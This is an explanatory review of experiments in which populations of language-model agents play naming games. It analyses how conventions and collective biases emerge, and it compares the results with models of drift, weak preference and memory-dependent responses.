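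This agreement cannot have come from interaction. On average, about 20 of the 24 agents play at least once in twenty random pairings, and each starts its first game with an empty memory. If the agents had been equally likely to choose each of the ten names, the chance of twenty matches in a row would have been one in 10²⁰.

Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list and ran the game again with eight models. Seven still formed a convention in every run. Six of those took about 1.5 to 2.6 times as long as before, although Bin Tareaf reports that range for all seven. The seventh, R1-Distill, took no longer than before and was the only model trained specifically to reason. The eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B, formed a convention in two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long.

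The ratios understate the change, because even agents that agree from the start need 50 games to meet SILICA's 95% threshold. With shuffled lists, the five models that had agreed at once needed 75 to 129 games. A run that finishes at game 75 can have had at most two mismatches in its last 50 games, so nearly all the disagreement must have occurred in the first 25 games, or about two games per agent. For a run that finishes at game 129, nearly all of it must have occurred in the first 79 games, or between six and seven per agent. Agents that had needed no interaction with unshuffled lists therefore needed a few games each.

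### Position or name?

Two simple explanations make different predictions about these experiments:

| | Same list for everyone | Separate shuffled lists |
|---|---|---|
| If agents choose the first name listed | Immediate agreement on that name | Few early matches, and any name can win |
| If agents share a strong preference for one name | Immediate agreement on that name | Immediate agreement on the same name |
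| What the five models did | Immediate agreement on the first name | Slower agreement, still on the same name |

The two explanations together fit both results, but neither does alone. The shared list order made agreement immediate, and once the order varied, a weaker preference for one name decided which name won.

Bin Tareaf's explanation shifts between a preference for certain names and a preference for their positions in the list. In the abstract, Bin Tareaf attributes the conventions to a shared preference over the names, and adds that negotiation reappears when something disrupts this preference. But shuffling the lists changes only the names' positions, so it should not disrupt a preference for a name. Elsewhere, Bin Tareaf concludes that the preference is for the name rather than its position, because the same name kept winning. Yet in the discussion, Bin Tareaf describes the fixed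 list as a cue that had hidden real negotiation, which fits the slowdown but means that position mattered.

R1-Distill's populations agreed equally quickly with both kinds of list, but the winning name changed from "A" to "E". This effect of list order was roughly the reverse of what happened in the other models. With so few runs, the change in name could also be partly due to chance.

Using the letter "A" as a name may have made it hard to separate two preferences. R1-Distill's result suggests that "A" came first in the fixed list, which would put the name models were most likely to favour in the position they were most likely to favour. A better test would keep one order for all agents but move "A" to the middle. Agents that follow position would then choose the new first name, while agents that prefer "A" would still choose "A".

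Bin Tareaf changed both the list order and how the program handled unreadable replies. In the original game, the program counted any unreadable reply as a choice of the first name, so a model that never gave a readable answer would have appeared to agree perfectly. With shuffled lists, the program replaced unreadable replies with a random name, which could slow agreement even if list order had no effect.

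The new rule probably explains little about the models that still agreed quickly. A random name usually produces a mismatch, so a population with more than about 3% unreadable replies would struggle to reach a 95% match rate. These models must have given readable replies nearly all the time, at least by the end of their runs, though they might have given more unreadable ones at the start, when their memories were empty. The new rule more plausibly explains the results for Qwen2.5-7B, which sometimes failed to agree at all. Running the shuffled lists with the old rule, and the fixed list with the new one, would show how much each change contributed.

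## Comparing the outcome with models of chance and weak preference

When a population of language models settles on "M", the agreement could come from reasoning, from a shared preference for "M" or from luck in the first few games. The minimal naming game produces agreement among agents that only keep and delete words, so agreement alone is weak evidence that the models do anything more than that. To interpret the result, researchers need to know how often "M" would win by chance and how often it would win if the agents slightly preferred it.

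Population geneticists have to work out whether a gene variant spread because it helped its carriers or because its carriers happened to have more offspring. Naming-game researchers have a similar problem and have borrowed the geneticists' terms. They call it drift when chance in sampling decides which label wins, and selection when a systematic preference does. A label that wins far more than its share of runs is a sign of selection, but we can't tell from its wins where the preference came from.

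### The minimal naming game with a fixed bias

Flint and colleagues adapt the minimal naming game by limiting it to two words and giving every agent the same bias toward one of them. An agent with both words on its list says the favoured one with probability p, instead of half the time, and p does not change with the agent's experience. An agent with only one word still says that word.

This bias has a larger effect in larger groups. Suppose p is 0.55 and also applies when agents choose their first word. With two agents, the first word spoken is the only one that enters the game, so the favoured word wins 55% of the time. With three agents it wins 56% of the time, and with 24 agents, by a rough calculation, about 70%. In a larger group, more of the random choices cancel out before either word gets far ahead, while the bias always favours the same word.

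Ashery and colleagues simulated this game with 24 agents, varying p in steps of 0.05. They concluded that even a small bias makes agreement on the favoured word inevitable. This is true for an infinitely large population, but at p = 0.55, about three in ten groups of 24 should still settle on the other word.

Flint and colleagues compared the game's predictions with simulated populations of 24 agents. The agents followed policies taken from four language models, and the simulations covered eleven pairs of ordinary words. Microsoft's Phi-4 came closest to the predictions, but its results were still far off for five pairs. For every pair, Llama-3.1-70B populations settled on the same word almost every time. In some cases the word that agents initially disfavoured won most often, which a fixed bias cannot explain.

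The mismatch suggests that a model's preference changes with its memory. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) points out two further differences from the classical game. Language model agents remember only a few interactions, and some populations of these agents stay in a mixed state where neither word takes over.

### A model of agents that learn from samples

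Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, proposes a different benchmark called Quantized Simplex Gossip. Each agent has a belief, which is a list of probabilities for the available labels. (The set of all such lists is called a simplex, and "quantized" refers to messages that contain whole labels instead of probabilities.) In each game, chance picks a speaker and a listener. The speaker draws a label at random according to its belief and says it. The listener then updates its own belief:

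x′ = (1 − a)x + ay

Here x is the listener's old belief, x′ is its new belief and y is the message, written as a probability of 1 for the label spoken and 0 for the others. The adaptation rate a, between 0 and 1, sets how far one message moves the listener's belief. If a listener gives "bem" a probability of 50% and hears "bem", that probability rises to 75% when a is 0.5 and to 55% when a is 0.1.

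Suppose there are two labels, "bem" and "tof", and every agent starts at 50–50. If speakers could send their whole belief, every listener would stay at 50–50. But a speaker has to name one label, even though it has no preference. The listener takes this arbitrary choice as evidence and becomes more likely to say the same label to someone else. Tanaka calls this mutual in-context learning. In-context learning is when a model adapts to information in its prompt without its weights changing.

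Tanaka measures agreement by averaging the agents' beliefs, squaring each label's average probability and adding up the squares. The total, U, is 1/K when K labels are evenly balanced and 1 when all agents are certain of the same label. One game moves the population average by (a/N)(y − x), where N is the number of agents. These movements cancel out on average, so no label has an advantage. But starting from an even balance, a movement in any direction increases U. The expected increase in the first game is

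a²(1 − 1/K) / (mN²)

where m is the number of labels in a message. In the ordinary game m is 1. If the speaker instead draws several labels and sends them all, y is their average, which is a more accurate picture of the speaker's belief. As m grows, the message approaches the whole belief and the increase shrinks to zero.

Under this model, the number of games needed for agreement grows roughly as mN²/a², so doubling the number of agents quadruples the number of games. The minimal naming game needs far fewer, about N log N when each agent starts with one of two words. In that game, a word that gets ahead tends to get further ahead. In Tanaka's model without preferences, a lead is as likely to shrink as to grow, so the population moves towards agreement by random drift. Tanaka does not prove that the population always reaches agreement when a is below 1, but in simulations one label tends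 to win each run.

### Adding a weak preference

Tanaka then gives speakers a slight preference for one of two labels. If a speaker's belief in label 1 is p, it says label 1 with probability

pe^h / (pe^h + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of saying label 1 by e^h. A positive h favours label 1, a negative h favours label 2, and h = 0 means no preference. If the agents start evenly balanced, the chance that label 1 wins is approximately

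1 / (1 + exp(−mNh/a))

The exponent measures the steady push of the preference relative to the random movement caused by sampling. Over one population round, the push is proportional to ah, and the variance of the random movement is proportional to a²/(mN). Dividing the push by the variance gives mNh/a. The preference is therefore more decisive in a larger population, because more of the randomness averages out, and less decisive when adaptation is faster, because each arbitrary message has a bigger effect.

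Selection starts to outweigh drift at a population size of about a/(m|h|), where |h| is the strength of the preference. At that size, the favoured label wins about 73% of runs.

Take h = 0.01, a = 0.5 and m = 1. A speaker that is otherwise undecided says the favoured label 50.25% of the time, and the crossover is at 50 agents:

| Agents | mNh/a | Runs won by the favoured label |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.16 | 54% |
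| 24 | 0.48 | 62% |
| 50 | 1 | 73% |
| 200 | 4 | 98% |
| 800 | 16 | practically 100% |

The figure for 24 agents is probably too high. The formula assumes that all agents have similar beliefs, which is most accurate when a is small. At a = 0.5 their beliefs differ a lot, and an agent that is almost certain of one label will say it despite a slight preference for the other. Tanaka's equations for disagreement between agents suggest that this roughly halves the exponent, giving about 56% for 24 agents. With 800 agents, the favoured label would still win practically every run.

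With 10,000 choices from agents with empty memories, a binomial test of neutrality at the 5% level would detect this preference only about 8% of the time, and it would wrongly flag a neutral model 5% of the time. Detecting the preference 80% of the time would take about 314,000 choices.

### Tests on GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5

To test the model, Tanaka ran populations of GPT-4o and of Claude Haiku 4.5 in much the same game that Minegishi and colleagues used. The game again had three made-up strings as labels and no points, but the memory held ten labels instead of 20. Each model played in populations of 2 to 32 agents, with five runs for each size.

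In both models, early agreement grew more slowly in larger populations, at a rate close to the predicted 1/N², where N is the population size. The number of games before agreement grew roughly as N². For each model, a single value of the parameter a fit the growth of agreement well at every population size. In a separate test with four GPT-4o agents and ten labels, speakers sent m labels at a time, with m between one and four, and the early growth of agreement slowed in proportion to 1/m, as predicted.

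These results support the model's account of how fast agreement develops, but the data are limited. Tanaka chose the value of a to fit the curves instead of measuring it separately, so the fit shows that one value works across population sizes but doesn't show that agents update their beliefs this way. The consensus times are also less reliable for larger populations. Each run stopped after 30 population rounds, and the averages include only runs that ended in agreement. Larger populations should need more rounds, so the cut-off probably excluded more of their slow runs and made their average times too short.

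Another experiment tested whether a weak preference matters more in a larger population. GPT-4o agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat". With 8 agents, the winner varied from run to run, but with 800 agents it was always "Cat". Between those sizes, the winner became steadily more predictable as the population grew.

Tanaka's formula predicts this result, but other explanations would also fit. Any systematic advantage for "Cat", even one that appears only after agents have some history, should become more decisive as randomness averages out. "Dog" and "Cat" also have meanings, so the preference may come from what the model learned about the words. That doesn't matter for testing how preferences grow, but the result can't show what happens with arbitrary labels.

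*Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs*, a later version of this work, adds a task in which agents choose between city budget plans identified only by neutral codes. The task has no correct answer and no reward, so agreement on one plan would not show that the plan was the best one.

### How weak preferences affect claims of neutrality

The two benchmarks give different estimates of how much a tiny preference matters. If agents in the minimal naming game favour one word 50.25% of the time, a rough calculation gives that word about 51% of wins with 24 agents and 56% with 800. Tanaka's formula, with a = 0.5, gives 62% with 24 agents and practically 100% with 800. In the minimal game, a lead grows quickly, so chance in the first few rounds often decides the winner before a slight preference has had much effect. In Tanaka's model, the outcome stays undecided for longer, and the preference influences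 it throughout.

This matters for Ashery and colleagues' finding that collective bias can emerge from agents that are individually unbiased. In their experiment with "Q" and "M", all four models had passed a test of neutrality. Populations of 24 agents then produced these results:

| Model | Choices of "M" with an empty memory | Runs won by "M", out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48.7% | 40 |
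| Llama-3.1-70B | 50.8% | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 |
| Llama-2-70b | 50.1% | 36 |

Chance alone could explain Claude's result. If each label had an even chance, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 would occur about 8% of the time, so these runs are only weak evidence of a collective bias.

Llama-3 provides the best evidence that a small initial preference does not fully explain the outcome. Its agents chose "M" slightly less than half the time before they interacted, yet "M" won every run. A fixed preference for "Q" should have made "Q" win more often. Even if the agents had no preference, 40 wins in a row would be almost impossible by chance.

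For Llama-3.1, whether a weak preference could explain the result depends on how strongly agents react to each game. Under the minimal naming game, even a 51.6% preference for "M", the upper end of the 90% interval from the neutrality test, would give "M" fewer than 60% of wins. But under Tanaka's model with a = 0.2, the measured preference of 50.8% would give "M" more than 95% of wins, so 40 wins out of 40 would not be surprising. Llama-2's true preference could also be large enough to affect the outcome if its agents adapted slowly.

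Passing a test at the 5% level therefore doesn't show that agents are unbiased. It would be more careful to state the largest preference compatible with the data and calculate how often the favoured label should win at the planned population size. That calculation also requires measuring how agents respond to their memories, because an empty-memory test doesn't provide a value for *a*.

### Measuring departures from the minimal game

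Benchmarks can also help explain how a population reaches agreement. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, published in August 2026, the language model only accepts or rejects the word proposed to a listener.

The study measures how often the model accepts a word that is already on the listener's list (a rate called π) and how often it accepts one that isn't (φ). The minimal game has π = 1 and φ = 0. A model can therefore make two kinds of error:

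- **Missed collapse:** the model rejects a word that the listener already has, so neither agent deletes its other words.
- **Repaint:** the model accepts a word that the listener doesn't have, so the listener replaces its whole list with an unfamiliar word.

These are errors only by the standard of the minimal game, since a literal reading of the prompt reverses its rules.

The researchers ran three models with up to 150 agents, at temperatures from 0.05 to 2.0:

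| Model | Accepts a word on the list (π) | Accepts a word not on the list (φ) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Nearly always at 0.05, about 55% at 2.0 | Up to about 50% early on at 2.0, then falling |
| Mistral-7B | Nearly always at every temperature | At most about 15% early on, then falling to zero |
| Phi-3-14B | About 75% at 0.05, about 30% at 2.0 | Close to zero at every temperature |

Temperature affected each model differently. Raising it from 0.05 to 2.0 made Llama take about four times as long to reach consensus, mainly because of repaints, but had almost no effect on Mistral. Groups of 150 Phi-3 agents took longest at the lowest temperature, even though they missed fewer collapses there. Their lists had grown to more than 30 words on average, compared with fewer than four at the highest temperature, so they had far more words to eliminate.

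A short equation shows when these errors should prevent agreement. With two words, A and B, let u be the share of agents with only A minus the share with only B, and let z be the share with both. In a very large population, the lead changes at the rate

du/dt = (z/2)(3π − 2φ − 1)u

If the expression in the middle brackets is positive, any lead grows. In the minimal game it equals 2, which is why an early lead is powerful there. If φ is zero, leads grow as long as the model accepts more than a third of the words already on the list. Repaints raise this threshold to half at φ = 0.25.

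At the highest temperature, Phi-3 fell just below the threshold, but its populations still agreed. The threshold is exact only for an infinitely large population, and a smaller one can reach agreement by chance. Some Phi-3 runs had not reached consensus when the simulation stopped, although the study describes consensus as universal. At the lowest temperature, the 150-agent populations still had long word lists after 175,000 games.

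Both rates are averages over all words, so they help explain whether and how quickly a population agrees, but not which word it chooses. Measuring them separately for each word would show whether the model accepts some words more readily than others. The study also used only one wording of the yes-or-no question, and another wording could change both rates.

### Separating a partner's influence from a shared default

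The benchmarks so far are based on how simple agents would behave. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) instead start with real conversations between models and estimate how much of each change of opinion came from the partner. Their agents discussed twelve topics, from climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi. Each agent began with an assigned opinion from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), then exchanged arguments with a partner for five rounds.

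Two agents can move closer together without influencing each other. Suppose a model's default opinion is +1, and one round of writing about the topic moves an agent halfway towards that opinion. Agents that start at −2 and +2 will move to −0.5 and +1.5, which halves the distance between them. Their average opinion also rises from 0 to +0.5, which shows the effect of the default, because the average would have stayed at 0 if they had moved equally far towards each other.

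Brockers and colleagues use this kind of difference to fit a statistical model with four influences on each agent:

- **Interaction:** a pull towards the partner's current opinion.
- **Topic bias:** a pull towards the model's default opinion on the topic.
- **Agreement bias:** a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. The researchers detect this by also asking about the opposite statement.
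- **Anchoring bias:** a pull on the second agent towards the first agent's initial opinion.

The strength of each influence can fade from round to round. Across all six language models, topic bias explained more of the opinion changes on its own than any other influence. Interaction came second for most models. In the two more capable models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-4.1-fast, the estimated effect of interaction tended to be larger than that of topic bias. Interaction had a larger share of the total change in these two models, but they also changed their opinions least.

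The researchers trained versions of the model Mixtral on Telegram messages with different views on climate change to test whether training could shift its default opinions. The opinions moved towards the views in the messages, which supports the researchers' interpretation of topic bias as a preference acquired in training.

Researchers could use a similar method for naming games by estimating separately how strongly each agent is drawn to its partner's label and to a favoured label. A choice between "Q" and "M" cannot change gradually, as an opinion on a five-point scale can, so the statistical model would have to predict the probability of each label from the agent's memory.

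Even then, the estimated influence of the partner would include any habit of following others that the model learned in training.

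## Finding where a collective bias comes from

A population shows a collective bias when it settles on one label more often than we would expect from its agents' individual biases. Ashery and colleagues concluded that such a bias can arise from interaction among agents that have no individual bias. Their measurements are also consistent with the model preferring one label only once its prompt contains a history of games.

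### Which labels win

If ten letters are equally good, each should win about a tenth of the runs. In Ashery and colleagues' populations, some letters won much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. The lists of letters were shuffled, so list order was not the cause.

Individual bias could explain part of the result for Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, which had failed the neutrality test with an empty memory. Llama-2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passed it, yet their populations also favoured particular letters. But Llama-2 had only 20 runs and Claude had 27, while each of the other models had 40. Even if all ten letters were equally likely to win, some letter would win at least five of 20 runs about 40% of the time.

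The results with "Q" and "M" are clearer. All four models had passed the neutrality test for these letters, yet "M" won at least 36 of 40 runs for every model except Claude. Ashery and colleagues also tried three other pairs of labels with Llama-3:

| Labels | More frequent winner | Runs won, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Q, M | M | 40 |
| X, Y | X | 40 |
| Alice, Bob | Alice | 40 |
| F, J | F | 24 |

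They count all four pairs as showing a collective bias, but the result for "F" and "J" could easily be due to chance. Two equally strong labels would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time.

In every pair, the more frequent winner comes first in the alphabet. This may be a coincidence, since four pairs would all point the same way by chance one time in eight, but it would be easy to test with more pairs. Nothing in the game refers to alphabetical order, so a consistent pattern would suggest a preference acquired in training.

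### How Llama-3.1 responds to one game

To find out when the preference for "M" appears, Ashery and colleagues measured Llama-3.1's choices at the start of the game, after one game and after two. With an empty memory, it chose "M" 50.8% of the time. After one game, an agent's memory contains the letter it said and the letter its partner said, so there are four possible histories:

| Agent said | Partner said | Chance of "M" in the next game |
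|---|---|---|
| Q | M | 95.1% |
| M | Q | 0.5% |
| Q | Q | 0.3% |
| M | M | 99.0% |

(The published version has 0.0951 in place of 0.951 for the first history. This is a misprint, since the chances of "Q" and "M" must add up to one.)

On average, the agent repeats the successful letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switches to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. Ashery and colleagues give the four histories equal weight because they are about equally likely when first choices are close to even. The average chance of "M" is then 48.7%, which is not significantly different from 50% (p = 0.110), and they describe the model as still neutral at this stage.

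### Swapping the labels in a history

Swapping "Q" and "M" throughout a history shows whether the model prefers one letter or only responds to what happened in earlier games. If it treats the letters alike, its probabilities should swap too:

p(M | history) = p(Q | swapped history)

The chances of "M" in the two histories should therefore add up to one. A total above one means the model leans towards "M", and a total below one means it leans towards "Q".

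After two games there are 16 possible histories. Ashery and colleagues report the eight in which the agent followed its usual rule in the second game, which should cover about 98% of cases. Here they are in swapped pairs, with "Q–M" meaning that the agent said "Q" and its partner said "M":

| Results of the two games | History | Chance of "M" | Swapped history | Chance of "M" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
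| Two mismatches | Q–M, M–Q | 0.549 | M–Q, Q–M | 0.848 | 1.397 |
| Mismatch, then match | Q–M, M–M | 1.000 | M–Q, Q–Q | 0.004 | 1.004 |
| Match, then mismatch | Q–Q, Q–M | 0.936 | M–M, M–Q | 0.159 | 1.095 |
| Two matches | M–M, M–M | 0.999 | Q–Q, Q–Q | 0.011 | 1.010 |

The eight chances add up to 4.506 and average 0.563, so the agent now chooses "M" about 56% of the time. A model that treated the letters alike would have a total of exactly 4, so the excess is 0.506. The two histories with two mismatches contribute 0.397 of this, or about 78%. The two histories with a match followed by a mismatch contribute another 19%, and the other four together contribute only 3%.

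If an agent says "Q", hears "M", switches to "M" and then hears "Q", each letter appears twice in its memory and neither has produced a match. Its usual rule is to switch to its partner's latest letter, which here is "Q", but it does so only 45.1% of the time. When the two letters are swapped throughout this history, the partner's latest letter is "M", and the agent switches to it 84.8% of the time. Ashery and colleagues single out this pair of histories as the clearest sign that the model does not treat the letters alike.

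The preference seems to matter most when the agent can learn little from its history. An agent that has just had a match almost always repeats the letter, whichever it is. After two mismatches, switching has already failed once, and the choice depends much more on the letters themselves.

### A preference for "Q" after one game

The same test casts doubt on the claim that Llama-3.1 is neutral after one game. After a mismatch, agents switched to their partner's symbol 99.5% of the time when it was "Q" and 95.1% of the time when it was "M". They also repeated a successful "Q" slightly more often than a successful "M".

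The reported p-value of 0.110 is what a binomial test would give for 1,949 choices of "M" out of 4,000, or 1,000 choices for each history. That test treats every choice as a coin toss. But the history makes nearly every choice close to certain, so the average varies much less between samples than coin tosses would. If there were 1,000 choices per history, the average of 48.7% is about six standard errors below 50%, which is very strong evidence of a preference for "Q".

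Llama-3.1 therefore seems to favour "Q" slightly after one game and "M" more strongly after two. A fixed preference for either letter could not produce this reversal. Ashery and colleagues report that an imbalance appeared by an agent's third game for all four models and every pair of labels they tested.

### The model before instruction tuning

To test whether instruction tuning had caused the bias, Ashery and colleagues repeated the measurements on the base version of Llama-3.1, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They used the random strings "XtmT2C" and "hsa1P6" as labels.

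After one game, the base model's chance of choosing "hsa1P6" rose from 50.6% to an average of 63.0%. The base model also followed the game much less closely than the tuned model did:

| After one game | Tuned model, "Q" and "M" | Base model, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a label that matched | 99.4% | 57.8% |
| Switches to its partner's label after a mismatch | 97.3% | 43.6% |

After one game, the base model favoured "hsa1P6" in all four possible histories, even when both players had just scored with "XtmT2C". After two games, it did so in 14 of 16. The researchers give an average probability of 59.2% at this stage, but their 16 probabilities average 62.7% when weighted equally.

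Ashery and colleagues conclude that they cannot attribute the bias to instruction tuning. The result shows that a model can acquire this kind of preference without instruction tuning, but it does not show that the tuned model's preference for "M" dates from its initial training. The labels were different, and the tuned model's preference appeared mainly after repeated mismatches, while the base model's appeared after any game.

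The researchers call the base model's preference a strong collective bias, although they read its probabilities directly from prompts, without running a population of agents. If agents based on this model played the game, they might never agree, because they would so often abandon a label that had just worked.

### Bias from interaction or from the model

Ashery and colleagues attribute the bias to interaction because it appears only after agents have built up different memories by playing with each other. Their university's press office made a stronger claim in *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, where Quadir describes biases that "couldn't be traced back to individual agents" and quotes Andrea Baronchelli, the study's senior author, as saying that bias can emerge "between agents—just from their interactions".

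*Reply to “Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage”*, which answers a critique about training data, likewise attributes collective bias to interaction and the accumulation of memories. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* similarly checks first-round choices to help ensure that later agreement reflects interaction and not a strong initial preference.

There is a good case for this view, because agents in the experiment acquire their histories only by playing, and no one would expect "M" to win all 40 runs based on an empty-memory test of Llama-3.1.

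But the probabilities after one and two games also suggest that the preference belongs to the single model, and that interaction supplies the histories it responds to. The model responds to a written record, and it would respond in the same way if an experimenter had made the record up. Ashery and colleagues note that the chance of "M" for a given memory does not depend on what the rest of the population is doing. An agent with no partner should therefore choose "M" 84.8% of the time after the history M–Q, Q–M, though Ashery and colleagues do not draw this inference from their measurements themselves.

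A symmetry argument supports the second reading. If a model passed the label-swapping test for every possible memory, including the empty one, then every run that ended in "M" would have an equally likely counterpart, with the two letters swapped throughout, that ended in "Q". Each letter would win half the time, whatever the size of the population. Interaction between such agents could still produce a convention, but not a bias towards a particular letter. A collective bias can therefore arise in this experiment only if the model treats the labels differently for at least some memories.

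When Flint and colleagues replaced the live models with stored policies, the simulated populations had almost the same collective biases. A single model's responses to written memories, combined with random pairing, were enough to reproduce the effect.

In Flint and colleagues' simulations, populations based on Qwen QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her" over "his", while those based on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 settled on "his". All four models had nearly identical preferences with an empty memory, so an empty-memory test cannot predict the winner. But the models may differ in how they respond to a history, which means the result fits both readings.

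The disagreement is partly about definitions. In the published version of their study, Flint and colleagues attribute collective outcomes to both each agent's history-dependent policy and the dynamics of the population, which gives the single model a clear role. But they still define individual bias by what an agent does with an empty memory, so a preference that one agent shows only after a few games does not count as individual bias.

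### Three parts of a collective bias

It is clearer to divide the effect into three parts:

| Part | How to measure it | Result for Llama-3.1 with "Q" and "M" |
|---|---|---|
| Starting preference | Ask the model to choose with an empty memory | "M" 50.8% of the time |
| Preference given a history | Give the model written histories and their swapped versions | "M" 48.7% of the time after one game and 56.3% after two |
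| Frequency of histories | Count how often each history occurs in a population | Little effect after two games, but probably much more later |

The starting preference is tiny here, but it can determine the outcome in other experiments. When every agent picks "A" from the full alphabet, they agree without any history of interaction. Bin Tareaf's populations may be an intermediate case. Even with shuffled lists, they agreed 2 to 28 times as fast as the classical model used for comparison, and usually on the same name as before.

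The averages for Llama-3.1 give each history equal weight, but a real population produces some histories more often than others. We can estimate how often each one occurs from the model's own probabilities. If all agents play their first two games at the same pace, weighting the histories by these frequencies lowers the average after two games from 56.3% to 55.8%. At this stage, nearly all of the excess therefore comes from how the model responds to a history rather than from some histories being more common.

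The effect of this preference should grow as the game continues. If agents choose "M" 56.3% of the time, a random pair will match on "M" in about 32% of games and on "Q" in about 19%. Since agents nearly always repeat a letter that has just worked, more of them will have memories full of "M" and will say "M" to others. Random pairing speeds this up because some agents will have played more games than their partners and already favour "M". For this reason, Ashery and colleagues call their 56.3% a conservative estimate. This feedback can turn a modest preference in the third game into 40 wins out of 40.

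How often agents reach each history can also determine which letter benefits. Ashery and colleagues point out that a prediction based on Llama-3.1's choices after one game would be "Q". The prediction fails because agents soon move on to histories in which the model is more likely to choose "M". Predicting the winner therefore requires knowing both how the model responds to each history and how often agents reach it.

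The claim that no single agent shows the bias is strictly true only of how often each history occurs, because only a population can produce histories. Yet by the symmetry argument, these frequencies can favour a letter only if the model already treats the letters differently. The main evidence for the claim is the empty-memory test, which measures only the starting preference. A single agent also shows a preference when given a history, which the test does not measure and which accounts for most of the early imbalance in Llama-3.1.

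Ashery and colleagues also make a more cautious claim that is easier to defend, which is that the collective bias is not easy to deduce from isolated agents. With two labels and a memory of five games, an agent can have 1,365 possible memories, including partly filled ones. A researcher who had measured the model's response to all of them would still need a simulation or further mathematics to find out which label wins.

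### Measuring the parts separately

Researchers could estimate the contribution of each part by editing the model's policy and running simulated populations. The 1,364 possible non-empty memories form 682 pairs that differ only in having the two letters swapped. Averaging the model's responses within each pair would make it treat both letters alike. After two mismatches, for example, an agent would switch to its partner's latest letter 65% of the time, whether that letter was "Q" or "M". Setting the starting preference to 50% as well would remove every difference between the letters, so each should win half the runs.

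The researcher could then restore the model's original responses for one group of histories at a time. If restoring the responses after two mismatches alone made "M" win nearly every run, that would confirm that they cause the result. If it had little effect, the cause would be the responses to longer histories, which the measurements after one and two games do not cover. The separate effects may not add up to the total, because a preference after one history changes how often agents reach another.

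*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) introduces a known bias by adding a fixed number to the model's score for one token before the software converts the scores into probabilities. At temperature 1, adding 0.4 multiplies that token's odds by about 1.5. The researchers varied this number in two tasks, a simple choice between two options and a test of gender bias in which one option was the name "Jane". They fitted an equation that predicts the group's average choice in each round from the previous round. The fit gave separate estimates of the model's own bias towards a token and the strength of interaction between agents.

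This method is useful because the added bias provides a scale for measuring the model's own. But the equation treats the model's own bias as a constant for each option, so it would poorly fit a model like Llama-3.1, which leans towards "Q" after one game and "M" after two. The fitted equation might count some of that change as an effect of interaction, even though a single agent shows the same change when given a written history.

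## Changing group size and network while the agents stay the same

Researchers can also separate the model's contribution from the population's by keeping every agent's responses fixed and changing only who meets whom. In *Group size effects*, Flint and colleagues do this by replacing the live model with a table of its probabilities. An agent with a given memory then responds the same way in a group of three as in a group of 10,000, so a systematic difference between the groups must come from the pattern of meetings.

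### Replacing the model with a table

For each of the 1,365 possible memories at H = 5, Flint and colleagues write the usual prompt and record the model's probabilities for the two labels in a table. The program then uses these probabilities to draw each agent's label instead of calling the model. A run ends when at least 98% of the last 3N games were matches, or after 1,000 population rounds.

This greatly reduces the number of calls to the models. A live population of 24 agents makes 720 choices over 15 population rounds. Running it 1,000 times for each of the 44 combinations of eleven word pairs and four models would take about 32 million choices, but the tables for all 44 combinations contain only about 60,000 entries.

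The table must record the order of past games as well as how often each label occurred. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) gave two sizes of Qwen2.5 a history containing one label twice and another once. When the label that appeared once came last, the 14-billion-parameter model favoured it in 91.6% of tests and the 32-billion-parameter model in 25.0%.

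Flint and colleagues' check on 64 of Phi-4's memories supports the individual table entries. The sampled answers differed significantly from the table in four cases, but still favoured the same word. In the 2025 preprint, they also compared simulated populations with live ones at several group sizes, using two word pairs with Phi-4 and one with Llama-3.1-70B, and the results matched closely. But they ran only 50 live populations at each size for Phi-4 and 20 for Llama, so the margins of error are up to about 14 and 22 percentage points. These comparisons also don't cover GPT-4o, which later produced the most surprising network results.

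In a larger group or on a different network, agents build up different memories, and their fixed policy determines how they respond to those memories. The outcome therefore depends on the policy as well as the group's structure. In the three-part division of collective bias, changing the structure changes only how often each history occurs.

### Amplification, bias from neutrality and reversal

Flint and colleagues used eleven word pairs from CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark for social stereotypes in language models. The pairs include "man" and "woman", "old" and "young", and "Black" and "White". The researchers use "strong convention" for the word that a model's populations usually settle on and "weak convention" for the other word.

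They simulated 1,000 populations of 24 agents for each model and pair, and found three relationships between the agents' first choices and the final outcome. Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o each provide an example of all three:

| Pattern | Agents with an empty memory | Populations of 24 | Example of a strong convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Favour one word | Favour the same word more | "Mexican" over "American" |
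| Bias from neutrality | Show almost no preference | Favour one word | "African" over "White" |
| Reversal | Favour one word | Favour the other word | "gay" over "straight" |

The minimal naming game with a fixed bias produces only amplification. It's harder to rule out a fixed bias when the agents seem neutral, because Flint and colleagues' threshold for neutrality still allows a split of about 50.7 to 49.3. The next table compares GPT-4o's results for "White" and "African" with a rough calculation of what the minimal game would produce if agents favoured "African" by that much:

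| Agents | Runs won by "African" | Minimal game with a 50.7% bias |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 51% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 52% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 68% |

With the same small preference for "African", the minimal game produces far fewer wins for that word than were observed, but Tanaka's model with a = 0.5 would give it more than 90% of wins with 100 agents. The results for this word pair could therefore still come from a tiny starting preference whose effect grows with group size. The reversal is better evidence that responses to history matter, because a fixed preference for "straight" cannot make "gay" win.

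### How group size changes the winner

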